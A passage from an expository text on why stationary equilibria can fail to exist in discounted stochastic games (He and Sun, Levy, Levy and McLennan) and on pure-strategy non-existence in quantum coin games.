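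*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) explains where the argument fails. The candidates are bounded measurable functions v that assign a vector of future payoffs to each state. Given v, the players face a one-shot game in each state, where a player's payoff is a weighted average of the current payoff and the expected value of v in the next state. Let R(v) be the set of measurable functions that select an equilibrium payoff of this game in each state. A fixed point of R gives a stationary equilibrium.

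Suppose that the one-shot game is always the one between Alice and Bob, whose equilibrium payoffs are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). These three points do not form a convex set, so R(v) is not convex. The graph of R is not closed in the weak* topology either. If the states are the numbers in [0, 1], we can define a function for each k that equals (2, 1) where the k-th binary digit of the state is 0 and (1, 2) where it is 1. As k grows, these functions converge weak* to the constant (3/2, 3/2), which is not an equilibrium payoff. They have no convergent subsequence in the norm topologies, so we would lose compactness if we used one of those finer topologies instead.

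Replacing each set of equilibrium payoffs by its convex hull restores both properties, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives a fixed point. This fixed point corresponds to an equilibrium in which everyone sees a public random signal before each round. The signal is needed because (3/2, 3/2) requires Alice and Bob to coordinate on a coin toss. He and Sun show that the state can sometimes serve as this signal. Suppose the state contains a random component r, such as a demand shock, with a continuous distribution that does not depend on the past. Expected future payoffs then depend on v only through its averages over r. Alice and Bob can go to the concert for half the values of r and to the lecture for the rest, which gives the average (3/2, 3/2) without an outside signal. He and Sun's more general condition also lets the distribution of r depend on finitely many features of the previous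 state and actions, and they apply it to price competition between two firms.

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, proved that some such restriction is necessary. In an informal version of his first example, there is one player for each n = 0, 1, 2, … and the state contains a sequence y = (y₀, y₁, …) of independent fair choices between 1 and −1. Player n chooses L or R, and then player n + 1 faces the sequence Ty = (y₁, y₂, …), unless the game ends. Player n wants to match player n + 1's action if y₀ = 1 and to choose the opposite if y₀ = −1. If we write 1 for L and −1 for R, pure stationary strategies fₙ in equilibrium must satisfy

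fₙ(y) = y₀ fₙ₊₁(Ty).

No measurable functions satisfy this equation. Applying it m times gives fₙ(y) = y₀y₁⋯yₘ₋₁ fₙ₊ₘ(Tᵐy). By the same equation, fₙ₊ₘ is the product of a fair sign and an independent factor, so its average over all sequences is zero. The average of fₙ is therefore zero even after we fix the first m entries of y, for every m. But a function of finitely many entries can approximate any measurable function as closely as we like, outside a set of small probability. So if fₙ were measurable, it would be zero almost everywhere, which is impossible because its only values are 1 and −1.

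Levy chose the payoffs so that mixing does not help. Each state for player n + 1 can follow two states for player n that differ only in y₀, and player n has a strict preference in at least one of them. To obtain a game with finitely many players, he lets the same players return after a cycle long enough that discounting makes the payoffs from their next turns negligible. The final game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, even after small changes to its payoffs, transitions or discount factor.

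In this example the next state is a deterministic function of the current state and actions. Economists often assume instead that all transition probabilities have densities with respect to one fixed measure, which guarantees stationary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0. Levy gave a second example, meant to show that exact stationary equilibria can still fail to exist, but McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, replaced it with an eight-player game that has no stationary equilibrium at any discount factor. The state is a number in [0, 1] that increases until the game ends. The payoffs depend on a function ρ that differs almost everywhere from every function that is differentiable almost everywhere. A path of Brownian motion has this property with probability one. Expected future payoffs are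 integrals, so they are differentiable almost everywhere. Levy and McLennan use this to show that two of the players are almost never indifferent, and that the behaviour of the others then leads to a contradiction.

### Pure strategies in quantum games

The argument fails in quantum games because the pure strategies do not form a convex set. Two complex numbers a and b with |a|² + |b|² = 1 describe a quantum coin, which shows heads with probability |a|² and tails with probability |b|² when measured. A player moves by applying a unitary matrix, a linear map that preserves the length of every vector.

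Suppose the coin starts as heads, player 1 applies U, player 2 then applies V, and player 1 wins if the coin shows heads. They choose their matrices without seeing each other's choice. Player 2 can win with certainty against any U by choosing the V that undoes U and then turns the coin over, and player 1 can win with certainty against any V by choosing its inverse. They cannot both win with certainty, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

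The unitary matrices form a compact set, and the probability of heads depends continuously on U and V. But the set is not convex, since an average of two unitary matrices need not be unitary. The average of leaving the coin alone and turning it over, for example, sends some nonzero vectors to zero. If the players can randomize over unitary matrices, Glicksberg's existence theorem applies. One equilibrium is for each player to turn the coin over with probability 1/2, since the other player then wins with probability 1/2 whatever they do. Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum games*, credit David Meyer with the results that a zero-sum game between two quantum players may have no pure equilibrium and always has a mixed one.

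*No fixed-point guarantee of Nash equilibrium in quantum games* attributes the lack of a guarantee to the payoff. The expected value of a physical measurement is quadratic in amplitudes such as a and b, so a set of best responses need not be convex. The paper assumes that the other hypotheses of the Fan–Glicksberg theorem hold when each player's strategy set is a whole Hilbert space. But a nonzero Hilbert space is not compact, and the set of unit vectors is not convex.
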